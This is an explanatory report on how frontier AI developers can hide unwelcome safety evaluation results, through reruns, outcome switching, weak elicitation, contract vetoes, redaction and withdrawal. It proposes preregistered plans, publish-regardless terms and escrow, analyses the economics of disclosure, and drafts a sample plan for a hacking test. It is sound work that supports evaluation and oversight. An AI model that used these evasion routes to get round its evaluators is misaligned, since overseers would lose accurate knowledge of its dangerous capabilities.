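# Committing in Advance to Publish AI Evaluation Results Whatever They Show

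## How an unwelcome evaluation result can disappear

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its maker controls it. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs first. Customers, investors, lawmakers and the public also have an interest in the results, but they mostly see what the developer chooses to show them. A developer gives up that choice when it commits to publishing a result before anyone knows what it will be. Scientists in several fields have worked under such commitments for years, and the people who evaluate AI models have begun to ask for them too.

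### The parties and the test

The evaluator is whoever runs the test, often a team inside the developer. An outside evaluator belongs to a separate organisation, such as METR, a nonprofit that studies how much models can do on their own, or SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. Some outsiders now work as embedded evaluators, inside the company with access to its systems and staff. OpenAI announced such arrangements with four organisations in November 2026, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models, under agreements that OpenAI describes as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

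Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. If the model turns out to be very good at hacking, for example, the developer might make it refuse certain requests from the general public. If it lies or does things nobody asked for, the developer might disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

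In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help criminals break into computer networks. The developer's security team builds 100 hacking exercises, each a small simulated network with a hidden file. The model gets five attempts at each exercise and solves it if it finds the file in any of them. The model solves 63 exercises, which is above the threshold of 60 at which the developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards before release.

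Real safety frameworks follow roughly this sequence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes internal teams first testing a model against capability thresholds, then testing the safeguards required if it crosses one.

Besides the number 63, the test produces a log of every attempt, a comparison with the threshold and, usually, a written report. The number means little to a reader without them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is Canadian government guidance, proposes that evaluators state at least the purpose of the measurement, the method, the model and its settings, and the limits and uncertainties of the result. Each of these can go missing separately.

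### Six points at which the 63 can vanish

A developer's suppression power is its ability to keep an unwelcome result from the public. The surest way to do this is never to commission the test. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) quote developers' policies on outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". They warn that a developer with discretion over reviews may order them when it expects good results. A model meant only for internal use can also go without outside tests that a planned public release would have triggered.

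*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 25% on independent replication because the developer promised outside testing of its safeguards only where it thought this was warranted. The same developer promised to share evaluation results with the public if it deployed the model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting was weak in areas where bad findings could damage their reputation or cause regulatory trouble, although interviewees also blamed a shortage of meaningful tests and of staff to run them.

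Suppose the team does run the exercises and gets its 63. It can run them again. Scores move between runs: the Frontier Model Forum notes that models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in the prompt, that settings such as temperature (which controls how random the output is) affect results, and that some variation is unavoidable. If every exercise were an independent draw with a 63% chance of success, nearly one rerun in four would land below 60, and a team that made five reruns would have about a three-in-four chance of at least one such score. Real scores would scatter less than this, since a model solves some exercises almost every time and others almost never. But the team can also help the number down through weaker elicitation, meaning poorer prompts, fewer tools or less effort to draw out the model's full ability. (On public leaderboards, where developers want high scores,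 private testing of several versions can distort the picture in the other direction.)

Rerunning a test is not misconduct in itself, and the Forum recommends it for results that are surprising or close to a threshold. It becomes a problem when a team reruns a test because of an unwelcome score of 63 but would have accepted a 57.

The developer could also leave the runs alone and change how it judges them. It could score only the first attempt at each exercise, which might lower the result from 63 to 41, or raise the threshold to 70. Reporting a different main measure from the planned one without saying so is called outcome switching. This kind of change can also be innocent. Capture-the-flag exercises like these may measure puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill, a question the Forum says reviewers should examine, and a team might discover the problem only after looking at the results.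 An honest team would then report both numbers and explain the change.

An outside evaluator makes quiet reruns and switches harder, at least in its own tests, but the developer may still be able to block the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers usually grant access to non-public information under custom contracts that the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes one such contract, under which evaluators may not publish confidential information without the company's consent. If the score counts as confidential, the company can veto its publication. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an "exit clause", which would let the developer block the findings while the evaluator still disclosed the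 purpose and dates of the review. The public would learn that somebody tested the model for hacking ability in June, but not that it scored 63.

An unwelcome result may disappear even if the developer has no veto. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model therefore has a reason to soften its report on the current one.

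A result can also disappear less obviously when the developer publishes only part of it. Suppose the developer adds safeguards, repeats the exercises, and finds that the model now refuses most of them and solves 6. It publishes the 6 and leaves out the earlier 63. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls this a problem because the model then looks less dangerous than it would be if somebody got around the safeguards. Redaction, which removes specified information from a report, can have a similar effect. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an incident at OpenAI in 2026, the terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. A broader METR report from the same year omitted some supporting context without marking each omission. Charnock and colleagues, who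 describe both cases, do not allege that anyone used these arrangements to hide a bad finding.

Finally, the developer can withdraw before publication. Evaluators normally share their findings with the developer first, so it may learn of the 63 before the work is finished. Because participation is mostly voluntary, the developer can then cut off access with 30 exercises left to run, leaving the evaluator with an incomplete data set under a confidentiality agreement. The developer can also cancel the public release and use the model internally, so that a promise to publish results on deployment never takes effect.

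### The four devices

A registered evaluation plan describes how the evaluator will run and score the test. The evaluator writes it before seeing any results and records it with a date that others can verify. For the hacking test, the plan would list the 100 exercises, the five attempts, the number of full runs, the elicitation methods and the threshold of 60. Researchers call this practice preregistration.

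With a registered report, a scientific journal's reviewers criticise the study plan before the results exist, and its editors provisionally accept the study based on its question and method. If the researchers then carry out the plan properly, the study is equally eligible for publication whether the result is 63 or 40.

A publish-regardless term is a clause in a developer's contract with an outside evaluator under which publication does not depend on the result or the developer's approval. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for terms close to this. Evaluators would keep full editorial control. Companies could ask for redactions only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

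Escrow means depositing the plan, the data or the results with a third party that must release them on a set date or after a set event. For example, a university might hold the logs of the hacking test, with instructions to release the scores 60 days after the last run.

The table assumes that each device is carefully drafted and that the developer keeps its written commitments but exploits any loopholes in them.

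| How the result disappears | Registered plan | Registered report | Publish-regardless term | Escrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody commissions the test | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| The developer reruns the test until the score improves | Closed for runs after registration, if the plan fixes their number | Closed for runs after acceptance, if the plan fixes their number | Open for the developer's own runs | Closed if every log goes straight to the holder |
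| The developer changes the measure or threshold | Closed: readers can compare report and plan | Closed: reviewers compare report and plan | Open: no measure fixed beforehand | Closed if the deposit includes the plan |
| The developer blocks the report | Open, though the plan reveals that a study took place | Open if a contract lets the developer stop submission | Closed | Closed if release needs no consent |
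| Only part comes out | Partly closed: readers can spot missing measures | Mostly closed for planned measures | Partly closed: depends on the redaction rules | Closed for whatever the holder must release |
| The developer withdraws | Open, though the unfinished plan stays on record | Open: acceptance does not force anyone to finish | Closed for existing findings, if the clause survives termination | Closed for material already deposited |

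Plans and registered reports mainly constrain how a test is run and scored, while contract terms and escrow mainly govern the release of its results. A developer that wanted to give up most of its power to suppress results would therefore need at least one measure from each pair, though no combination of them helps with the first row.

### Why the commitment has to come first

Before the test, the developer does not know whether it will get a 63 or a 40. A promise to publish has some value then, because a 40 is more convincing if everyone knows that a 63 would also have been published. Once the developer has a 63, the promise can only hurt it. Managers who would have signed the promise before the test may now object that the exercises were unrealistic, the elicitation was too generous, or the details would help attackers. Some of these objections may be right, which makes them hard to overrule.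 The two sides can agree much more easily on what counts as a dangerous detail before they know whose case the definition will help. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that settling access beforehand reduces the risk that a developer restricts it once a review is under way.

The stricter the publication rule, the more tempted developers are to commission no evaluation at all. Charnock and colleagues accept that an exit clause could make developers more willing to take part, but they still recommend guarantees that developers cannot block publication. Those guarantees seem the better choice where another rule already requires the test. Where testing is optional, they may only move the suppression earlier, from publication to the decision to test.

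A promise to publish can also only appear to be made in advance. A developer that has privately run the exercises and seen a score of 40 gives up very little by promising to publish whatever an outsider finds next week. The promise has to come before the developer's own trial run as well.

### A right to publish, a duty to publish and a duty to test

A right to publish means the developer cannot stop the evaluator from publishing, while a duty to publish means the evaluator or the developer must release the result by a certain time. An evaluator with a right but no duty may still withhold the 63, perhaps because it wants access to the next model or lacks the staff to write a public report.

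SecureBio's published principles strongly protect its right to publish. It controls the analysis and text of its public reports, takes no funding that depends on results, and gives developers no authority to redact unfavourable findings. But it plans to keep publishing its own reports "when necessary and helpful for transparency and integrity", which leaves the decision with SecureBio. Charnock and colleagues come closer to a duty to publish by recommending that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A publish-regardless term creates a right if it only removes the developer's veto, and a duty if it also sets a deadline.

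Neither helps if there is no test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further here than the company policies, because it requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety-framework provisions, but that does not necessarily require anyone to run the 100 exercises. A duty to test also does not by itself oblige anyone to publish the score.

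### When no outsider is present

Developers run most evaluations themselves. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, not a replacement, and Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 voluntary outside assessment was concentrated among a few developers. A publication commitment that works only when an independent evaluator is involved would therefore miss most of the results that matter.

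The registered plan is the easiest of these measures to use inside a company, since an internal team can file one as well as anybody else. Company researchers can also submit a registered report, and the journal's reviewers then supply some of the missing outside scrutiny. The term requiring publication whatever the result is the hardest to apply. A company cannot make a contract with itself, so the closest substitute is a public promise, and nobody outside the company holds the data that would reveal a breach. Escrow can partly solve this problem if the testing software sends each log to the escrow holder automatically, before any manager has seen the score. But the holder receives only the runs that go through that software. An engineer can still try the 100 exercises on another machine first, and the company can decide whether to register a plan after seeing the result.

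## Why readers cannot infer a hidden result from silence

Outsiders can infer a bad result from a developer's silence only if they know that a test took place, and with AI models they often don't. A well-known argument in economics, that nobody needs commitments to publish, is sound but depends on this knowledge. If customers and regulators know that a developer tested its model for hacking ability, and the developer doesn't disclose the result, they can assume it was bad. A developer with a decent result will therefore publish it to escape that suspicion, and in the end only the very worst results stay hidden.

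### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many apples each box contains. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If a label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and may as well state the true number.

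The hacking test from the previous section works the same way if we score each model by the share of exercises it fails to solve, so that a higher score is better news. The model that solved 63 out of 100 then scores 0.37, and one that solved 40 scores 0.60. Suppose many developers run the test, everyone knows this, and every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If all of them stayed silent, readers would assume each model had the average score, 0.50. Developers with higher scores, including the one with 0.60, would therefore gain by publishing. Once they publish, silence implies a score below 0.50, or 0.25 on average, so everyone between 0.25 and 0.50 publishes too, including the developer with 0.37. The estimate for the remaining silent developers drops to 0.125, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

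Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data he has about a product but cannot misreport any. The buyer's best policy is to assume that whatever the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as it could be, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Both arguments hold only if the seller's statements are true, checkable and free to publish. Buyers and sellers must also agree on which results are better. Buyers don't need past experience with the seller, but they must think through its motives, which may be a lot to expect of the public. Suppose everyone knows about the hacking test, but half the readers naively credit a silent developer with 0.50 while the other half are properly sceptical. If the developer cares about the average opinion, it will hide any score below one third.

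The most troublesome assumption is that buyers know what information the seller has. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can effectively verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested studying a salesman whose number of data points nobody can check, but did not pursue it. He did consider a buyer who can absorb only a few data points, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a developer runs twenty tests and announces only the best five results, a reader needs some idea of how many tests there were to discount the results in this way.

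### When nobody knows whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In his model, a manager has information only some of the time, and investors cannot tell when. A manager with nothing to report cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. Shishkin (2023) gives the example of a drug company whose test results may be inconclusive or may not have arrived by the time of the decision.

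Now suppose each developer ran the hacking test only with probability p. Readers know p but not which developers ran the test. Developers that ran it publish scores above some threshold t and hide scores below it.

Silence now comes from two groups. Developers that never ran the test make up a share 1 − p of the total, and readers expect their models to average 0.50. Developers that ran it and hid the score make up a share p × t, and their scores average t/2. The average over everyone who is silent is therefore

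[(1 − p)/2 + p t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p t].

This has to equal t. If readers credited silent developers with more than t, a developer scoring just above t would do better by hiding its score as well. If they credited them with less, a developer scoring just below t would do better by publishing. Setting the average equal to t and collecting terms gives

p t²/2 + (1 − p) t − (1 − p)/2 = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

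| Probability that a test took place (p) | Developers hide scores below (t) | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | – |

With p = 0.5, 100 out of 200 developers never ran the test, and their average is 0.50. Of the 100 that did, about 41 hide scores averaging 0.21. The average across all 141 silent developers is 0.41, which matches the cutoff below which developers hide their scores. Unravelling begins as before but soon stops, because the untested developers keep the average up. The developer with 0.37 stays silent, and readers credit it with 0.41, which corresponds to a model that solves about 59 exercises. Its model actually solved 63, so readers place it below the 60 at which the developer's own safety policy requires extra safeguards.

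When readers are 90% sure that a test took place (p = 0.9), the threshold falls to 0.24 and the same developer publishes. Even when they are 99% sure, developers can still hide the worst 9% of scores. The threshold reaches zero only at p = 1.

Readers' estimate of 0.41 is correct on average for silent developers as a group, but readers can't tell a model that scored 0.37 from one that scored 0.05 or one that nobody tested. They also underestimate the models of developers that never ran the test, assigning them 0.41 instead of 0.50.

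A hidden result sometimes comes out later. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, pointed out that if investors learn bad news from another source, a manager may release information showing that things are not as bad as investors feared. This suggests that the manager had the information earlier and withheld it. An AI developer might do the same after a hacking incident by publishing a months-old score that is mediocre but better than people now assume.

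### What a public record of tests would change

With a public record of every test begun, readers would know that the listed tests took place (p = 1) and, if the record were complete, that no others did. The developer with 0.37 would then have to publish its score or let readers assume the worst, even though no rule required it to publish. *Trials, tricks and transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) reaches a similar result for clinical trials. In its model, a compulsory registry of trials and a voluntary database of results can together be enough to make every trial and result known.

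Requiring developers to list their tests is a modest requirement with a large effect. The list reveals no trade secrets about how a model works and nothing that would help an attacker, so developers should find it easier to accept than an order to publish full reports.

A record of when tests begin still lets developers hide some results, because some tests fail. Suppose one registered test in ten breaks down for technical reasons, and outsiders can't tell which. The equation applies again, with p now the chance that a test produced a usable score, and developers can hide every score below 0.24. To prevent this, the record would also need a deadline for the developer to either report a result or show that the test failed. It would also need to list the number of runs. Otherwise a developer could register one test, run it six times and report the best score, which is the problem Milgrom left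 open.

### Who owns a rating

In January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its first corporate governance rating to a US company, the mortgage firm Fannie Mae. Companies that bought these ratings could choose whether to publish them, and the agency said most did not. It also promised not to reveal which companies had asked for a rating.

Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada (2009), in *The ownership of ratings*, worked out when an agency would sell clients ownership of their ratings, meaning the right to decide whether anyone else sees them. They found that clients hide ratings only if they were unsure of their own quality when they hired the agency and outsiders could not see that they had hired it.

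Faure-Grimaud and colleagues explain the mechanism in a 2007 working paper. A company starts with a private estimate of its quality, which may be wrong by up to θ, and decides whether to buy an exact rating, which costs the agency c to produce. A company that already knows its quality has no use for a right to hide, because it won't buy a rating that would be poor. A company that is unsure may buy a rating, be disappointed, and want to pass as a company that never bought one. It can't do that if investors can see that it hired an agency, and unravelling starts again. When agencies compete, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and c is moderate, some ratings stay hidden if and only if θ is larger than c.

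Competition also determines who owns the rating. Competing agencies can charge no more than their costs, and when θ is larger than c they sell full ownership to the client for a flat fee. A monopoly agency makes more money by keeping ownership, rating companies for free and charging them to release the result. If quality is evenly spread across companies, the monopoly agency rates every company and every rating is released, because being unrated looks so bad. Investors therefore get less information when agencies compete than when one agency has a monopoly.

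AI evaluation resembles the competitive case in some respects. An evaluator that needs the developer's consent to publish confidential findings has in effect given the developer ownership of the rating. Developers also plausibly meet the uncertainty condition, since one reason to commission an outside test is to find out what a model can do. The comparison is loose, because AI evaluators often compete for access and goodwill rather than on price. But if the comparison holds, the most useful change would be to make it public when a developer hires an evaluator.

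This makes the exit clause discussed by Charnock and colleagues look better, because the public still knows about the review even when the developer blocks its findings. If readers assumed the worst about any blocked review, developers would rarely use the clause. But developers can have respectable reasons to use it, such as protecting trade secrets. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues credit Verrecchia with showing in 1983 that a cost of disclosure can explain why managers withhold information. In the hacking example, if publishing hurts a developer as much as a 0.1 drop in its score would, it will hide scores below 0.2 even when everyone knows about the test.

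Their model also lets the agency and the client rewrite their contract after both have seen the rating. If the rating is poor, the client will pay to hide it and the agency loses nothing by agreeing, so they will drop a promise to publish everything. An AI evaluator that wants access to the developer's next model could be tempted to do the same without being paid. A commitment to publish regardless of the result therefore needs a safeguard against both parties agreeing to drop it. For example, the commitment could be public from the start, or someone else could have the right to enforce it.

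### Could disclosure lead to less testing?

The hacking example can also show how strongly publicity might discourage developers from testing at all. Suppose half the developers can run the test, at a cost equivalent to 0.1 on the score scale, and the other half cannot. No developer knows its score in advance, and each cares only about what readers think of its model.

If developers can hide results, one that runs the test gets credit for its actual score when that is above 0.41, and for 0.41 otherwise, which averages about 0.59. A developer that doesn't test gets 0.41. The gain of 0.17 is more than the 0.1 cost of testing, so every developer that can run the test does so, and readers see about 59% of the scores. If every test is on a public record, a developer that tests can expect 0.50 on average, but one that doesn't also gets 0.50, because readers have no reason to think it worse than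 average. Testing still costs 0.1 but gains nothing, so nobody tests and readers see no scores. The public record has this effect even without a duty to publish.

Dahm and colleagues found the same kind of deterrence in their model of clinical trials, where full transparency reduces what companies gain from trials and so their incentive to run them. Henry (2009), in *Disclosure of research results*, argues that mandatory disclosure can also discourage research. When outsiders cannot see how much research a company has done, a company that presents three favourable studies looks the same as one that did five and buried two. To prove its honesty, it has to do more research than it would if outsiders could observe its effort, and it discloses everything it finds. The extra research can benefit society, so mandatory disclosure can do harm by removing the reason for it.

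These results come from theoretical models, and none of them estimates how strongly AI developers would react. In the hacking example, the developer is deterred from testing only because it has no use for the score except to impress readers. Real developers also need scores for their own release decisions. If knowing the score is worth more than 0.1 to the developer, it will run the test even under full publicity. Deterrence is a more serious worry for optional outside tests, where much of the benefit to the developer is public credibility. It is also worse for tests of dangerous capabilities than for tests of product quality, because if the test isn't run, neither the developer nor the public gets the warning.

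Deterrence also depends on readers treating an untested model as average. They shouldn't if they think the developer already has a good idea of how the test would go. A company that has used a model internally for months probably does, so its decision not to test is itself a bad sign. Customers can refuse to buy untested models, and a legal duty to test would take away the developer's option not to test.

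Even if fewer tests are run, readers may learn more from those that remain. In their rating model with competing agencies, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that mandatory disclosure can make companies with weaker prospects stop applying for ratings, but it also reveals ratings that companies would have hidden. The public could therefore end up with more or less information overall. Henry similarly found that mandatory disclosure becomes more attractive when companies withhold evidence. The harm he describes arises when companies would have disclosed everything anyway, which seems unlikely for developers that can keep a test's existence secret.

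Finally, public testing can change when a developer stops testing. Herresthal (2020) compared hidden with observable testing and found that an observed tester may stop early even though further tests could benefit both the tester and the person relying on the results. For example, an AI developer whose first two runs look good may not want to risk a third. Under some conditions, the person relying on the results is better off when testing is hidden. A registered plan can address early stopping by fixing the number of runs in advance, although a developer that expects bad results could still register a smaller number.

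## Writing and registering the evaluation plan

A registered plan limits a developer's choices only where it is specific. "We will test the model's hacking ability" leaves open almost every choice that could turn a score of 63 into a 53. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. Vaccaro simulated an experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to pull an estimate towards a number one has just seen, using language models as the subjects. Varying the model family, the system prompt, the questions, the treatment of outliers and a few other choices produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed strong, human-like anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse.

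Running another version of an evaluation on a model takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas researchers who study people have to recruit and pay participants for each extra version. A team testing a model can therefore search through dozens of versions without deciding to cheat. Before the first run, the plan has to specify which versions the team will use.

### The claim, the model and the effort

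The plan begins with the claim that the test will support or refute. If the team writes only "assess cyber capabilities", and the model then succeeds in 63 of 100 exercises, the team can decide afterwards that the test was about the ten hardest networks, which the model never broke into. A usable plan commits the team to one specific claim, such as "the model can find the hidden file in at least 60 of the 100 exercises".

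The plan should also specify which model the team will test. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a team that may test any of them can report the most convenient one. Vaccaro recommends recording the exact identifier and access date of a model that runs on a company's servers. For a model that anyone can download, the plan should give the hash of its file, a short code that identifies it. If the final version doesn't exist yet, the plan can give a rule for choosing it, such as "the first checkpoint that the developer nominates for release". It should also state which safeguards are active, since the score on the hacking test was 63 without them and 6 with them.

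Evaluators sometimes object that models change too quickly for a plan to be registered in advance, but the plan can pin the model version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that give only some participants access to an AI system, lists model updates during a study as a threat to its validity and recommends pinning. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older rulebook for a public leaderboard, required the listed version to stay the same while it was on the board. By the end of the test, however, the developer may intend to release a different version. The plan can require one more full run on the released version and publication of both results, so that the developer can't use each update as an excuse to start again.

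The entries on elicitation and tools commit the evaluators to a level of effort, so they can't later try less hard. Vaccaro warns that the budget for tokens (the word fragments that models process), turns and tool calls can change both an agent's strategies and its performance. The plan should therefore state how long engineers will work on the prompts, how many tokens, turns and tool calls the model may use on each attempt, and which tools it gets. This can't force the engineers to do good work, but if the plan gives them ten days, a reader who thinks a criminal gang would take three months can point that out.

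In Vaccaro's template, researchers also list the prompts and models they have already tried in pilots. Trying fifteen prompts is not necessarily wrong, but a researcher may have chosen the final one because it gave the expected result. In a test for dangerous abilities, engineers may instead have chosen the prompt that drew out the least of those abilities.

### The number of runs

A developer that may choose among several runs can choose the luckiest. Suppose it tests 27 equally good variants of a model. Each score is the true ability plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution. Write Φ(x) for the chance that one error stays below x standard deviations. The chance that all 27 do is then Φ(x)²⁷, which equals one half when Φ(x) is about 0.975, or x is about 1.95. The average of the largest error is slightly higher:

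∫ x · 27 φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.00,

where φ is the normal density. The best of 27 equally good variants should therefore score about 2 standard deviations above their shared mean through noise alone.

In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer wants a low score, so the calculation uses the lowest run instead of the highest. Under the earlier simplification that every exercise is an independent draw, a model that solves 63 of 100 exercises on average has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.63 × 0.37), or 4.8 exercises. The lowest of just three runs should therefore fall below the threshold of 60. The last column applies the same multipliers to a leaderboard with a standard deviation of 11 points.

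| Runs or variants | Expected extreme, in standard deviations | Lowest hacking score | Gain on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 59 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 56 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 53 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 52 | 25 |

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where the public compares answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, scraped about 5,800 of these comparisons between January and March 2025. They found 27 unreleased Meta model variants in March alone, just before Meta launched Llama 4, and 10 from Google over the whole period. Developers could see each variant's score and did not have to publish it.

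Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a competing developer, and they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to measure the effect. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 variants added about 50 points, but a summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for only 10.

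LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed these numbers in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, and that any developer could test variants. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade to nothing as new votes arrived.

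The two sides mostly disagree about how much scores vary. The boost is the multiplier in the table times the standard deviation, so 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard deviation of about 5, and 50 points from 20 variants implies about 27. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation was about 11, and the best of 27 identical models would gain 22 points, more than the gap that contained four other models. If the variants really differ, scores vary more, but part of the gain is real because the developer has found a better model, which LMArena considers a good thing. This can't be settled for Meta's variants because Singh and colleagues had no access to their scores.

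A better variant is only useful to the public if the developer releases it. The operator complained, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to optimise for human preference.

Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit of perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena promised a milder remedy. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The policy LMArena (2025) published in September similarly marked every model tested anonymously before release, but it required "enough" votes instead of 2,000, a good example of a vague entry.

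The operator, now called Arena, requires a developer that offers a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, April 2026). Arena also says in this policy that it cannot stop a test of a public model once it has begun and that it will release the score. But a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants, receive the scores privately and withdraw a variant early, so a reader can't tell whether a leading model was the best of three variants or of 27.

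### Scoring, exclusions and the decision

The plan needs one main measure, so that nobody can later replace the five-attempt score of 63 with the first-attempt score of 41. It can list other measures as secondary. A simple program can check whether the model found a hidden file, but if another AI model grades the answers, Vaccaro's template requires the plan to include the grading model's exact version and instructions.

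Exclusions need more care than they usually get. Suppose the team decides that ten exercises the model solved were faulty. The score drops from 63 out of 100 to 53 out of 90, or 59%, which is under the threshold. Refusals create a similar problem. If the model refuses ten exercises, the team can count them as failures, drop them or keep asking until the model attempts them, and each choice gives a different score.

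A stopping rule prevents the team from adding runs until they get the average they want, or from stopping early because they already have it. The plan should also cover what happens if the developer cuts off access to the model partway through.

The entry on the decision links the score to a judgement about risk. A plan that says only "Results will inform our risk assessment" permits any judgement after any score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. The gap between those two thresholds matters because scores vary from run to run. Under the independent-draw assumption, a model that solves 63 exercises on average would have a mean below 60 over three runs about one time in eight, so a 59 is not proof of safety. Finally, the plan needs a publication date that does not depend on the model's release.

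### A plan for the hacking test

In this example, an outside evaluator registers the plan on 1 June. The right-hand column is the complete plan.

| Item | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Assess cyber capabilities" | Without safeguards, the model can find the hidden file in at least 60% of the 100 exercises. |
| Model | "Our latest model" | The first checkpoint that the developer nominates for release after 1 June, with the hash of its file. If the developer releases a different one, the evaluator does one more full run on that. |
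| Earlier runs | "Some piloting" | In May the developer tried 12 of the exercises on an older checkpoint, which solved five. It compared four prompts. |
| Elicitation | "Reasonable effort" | Two engineers spend ten working days on prompts, using 20 practice exercises that do not count. They add the final prompts to the plan, word for word, before the first scored run. Each attempt may use 2 million tokens. |
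| Tools | "Standard tools" | A Linux terminal, Python and a network scanner. No internet access. |
| Runs | "Several" | Three full runs without safeguards, with five attempts at each exercise, and one full run with safeguards. |
| Scoring | "Success rate" | The model solves an exercise if any of the five attempts finds the file. The main score is the mean of the three runs without safeguards. First-attempt scores are secondary. |
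| Exclusions | "We remove faulty data" | Refusals and timeouts count as failures. If the simulated network crashes, the evaluator repeats the attempt once. After a second crash the exercise drops out of every run. If more than five drop out, the evaluator reports a failed test. |
| Stopping rule | "Until results are stable" | Testing ends after the planned runs, whatever the scores. If the developer withdraws access, the evaluator reports everything it has. |
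| Decision | "Results will inform our risk assessment" | At 60% or more, the extra safeguards apply. Below 50%, the evaluator concludes that the model falls short of the threshold. In between, nobody may cite the test as evidence of safety. |
| Publication | "After internal review" | Every score within 60 days of the last run, and by 31 August at the latest, even if the developer cancels the release. |

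### What the published templates require

Vaccaro's template is the closest to this table, though it is for behavioural experiments rather than safety tests. Researchers fill in entries on models, prompts, pilots, grading and exclusions. They must also name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting its result, and state which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory.

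*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol that covers the whole evaluation project and applies to any kind of AI system. The team sets its goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan, and registers all this before going further. It may return to an earlier stage, but it has to document and justify each deviation. The protocol is particularly for small and medium-sized teams without an established procedure. Carro and colleagues, two of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, suggest that it could also supply the requirements in an evaluation contract. They complain that the reports large developers publish with their models give little information about whether the developers ran tests that they left out.

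*STREAM* applies later, when the developer writes its report. For chemical and biological benchmarks, the report should give the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It should also state what evidence would overturn its conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. A developer that registered nothing could apparently satisfy this last point by saying so, so *STREAM* encourages registration without requiring it.

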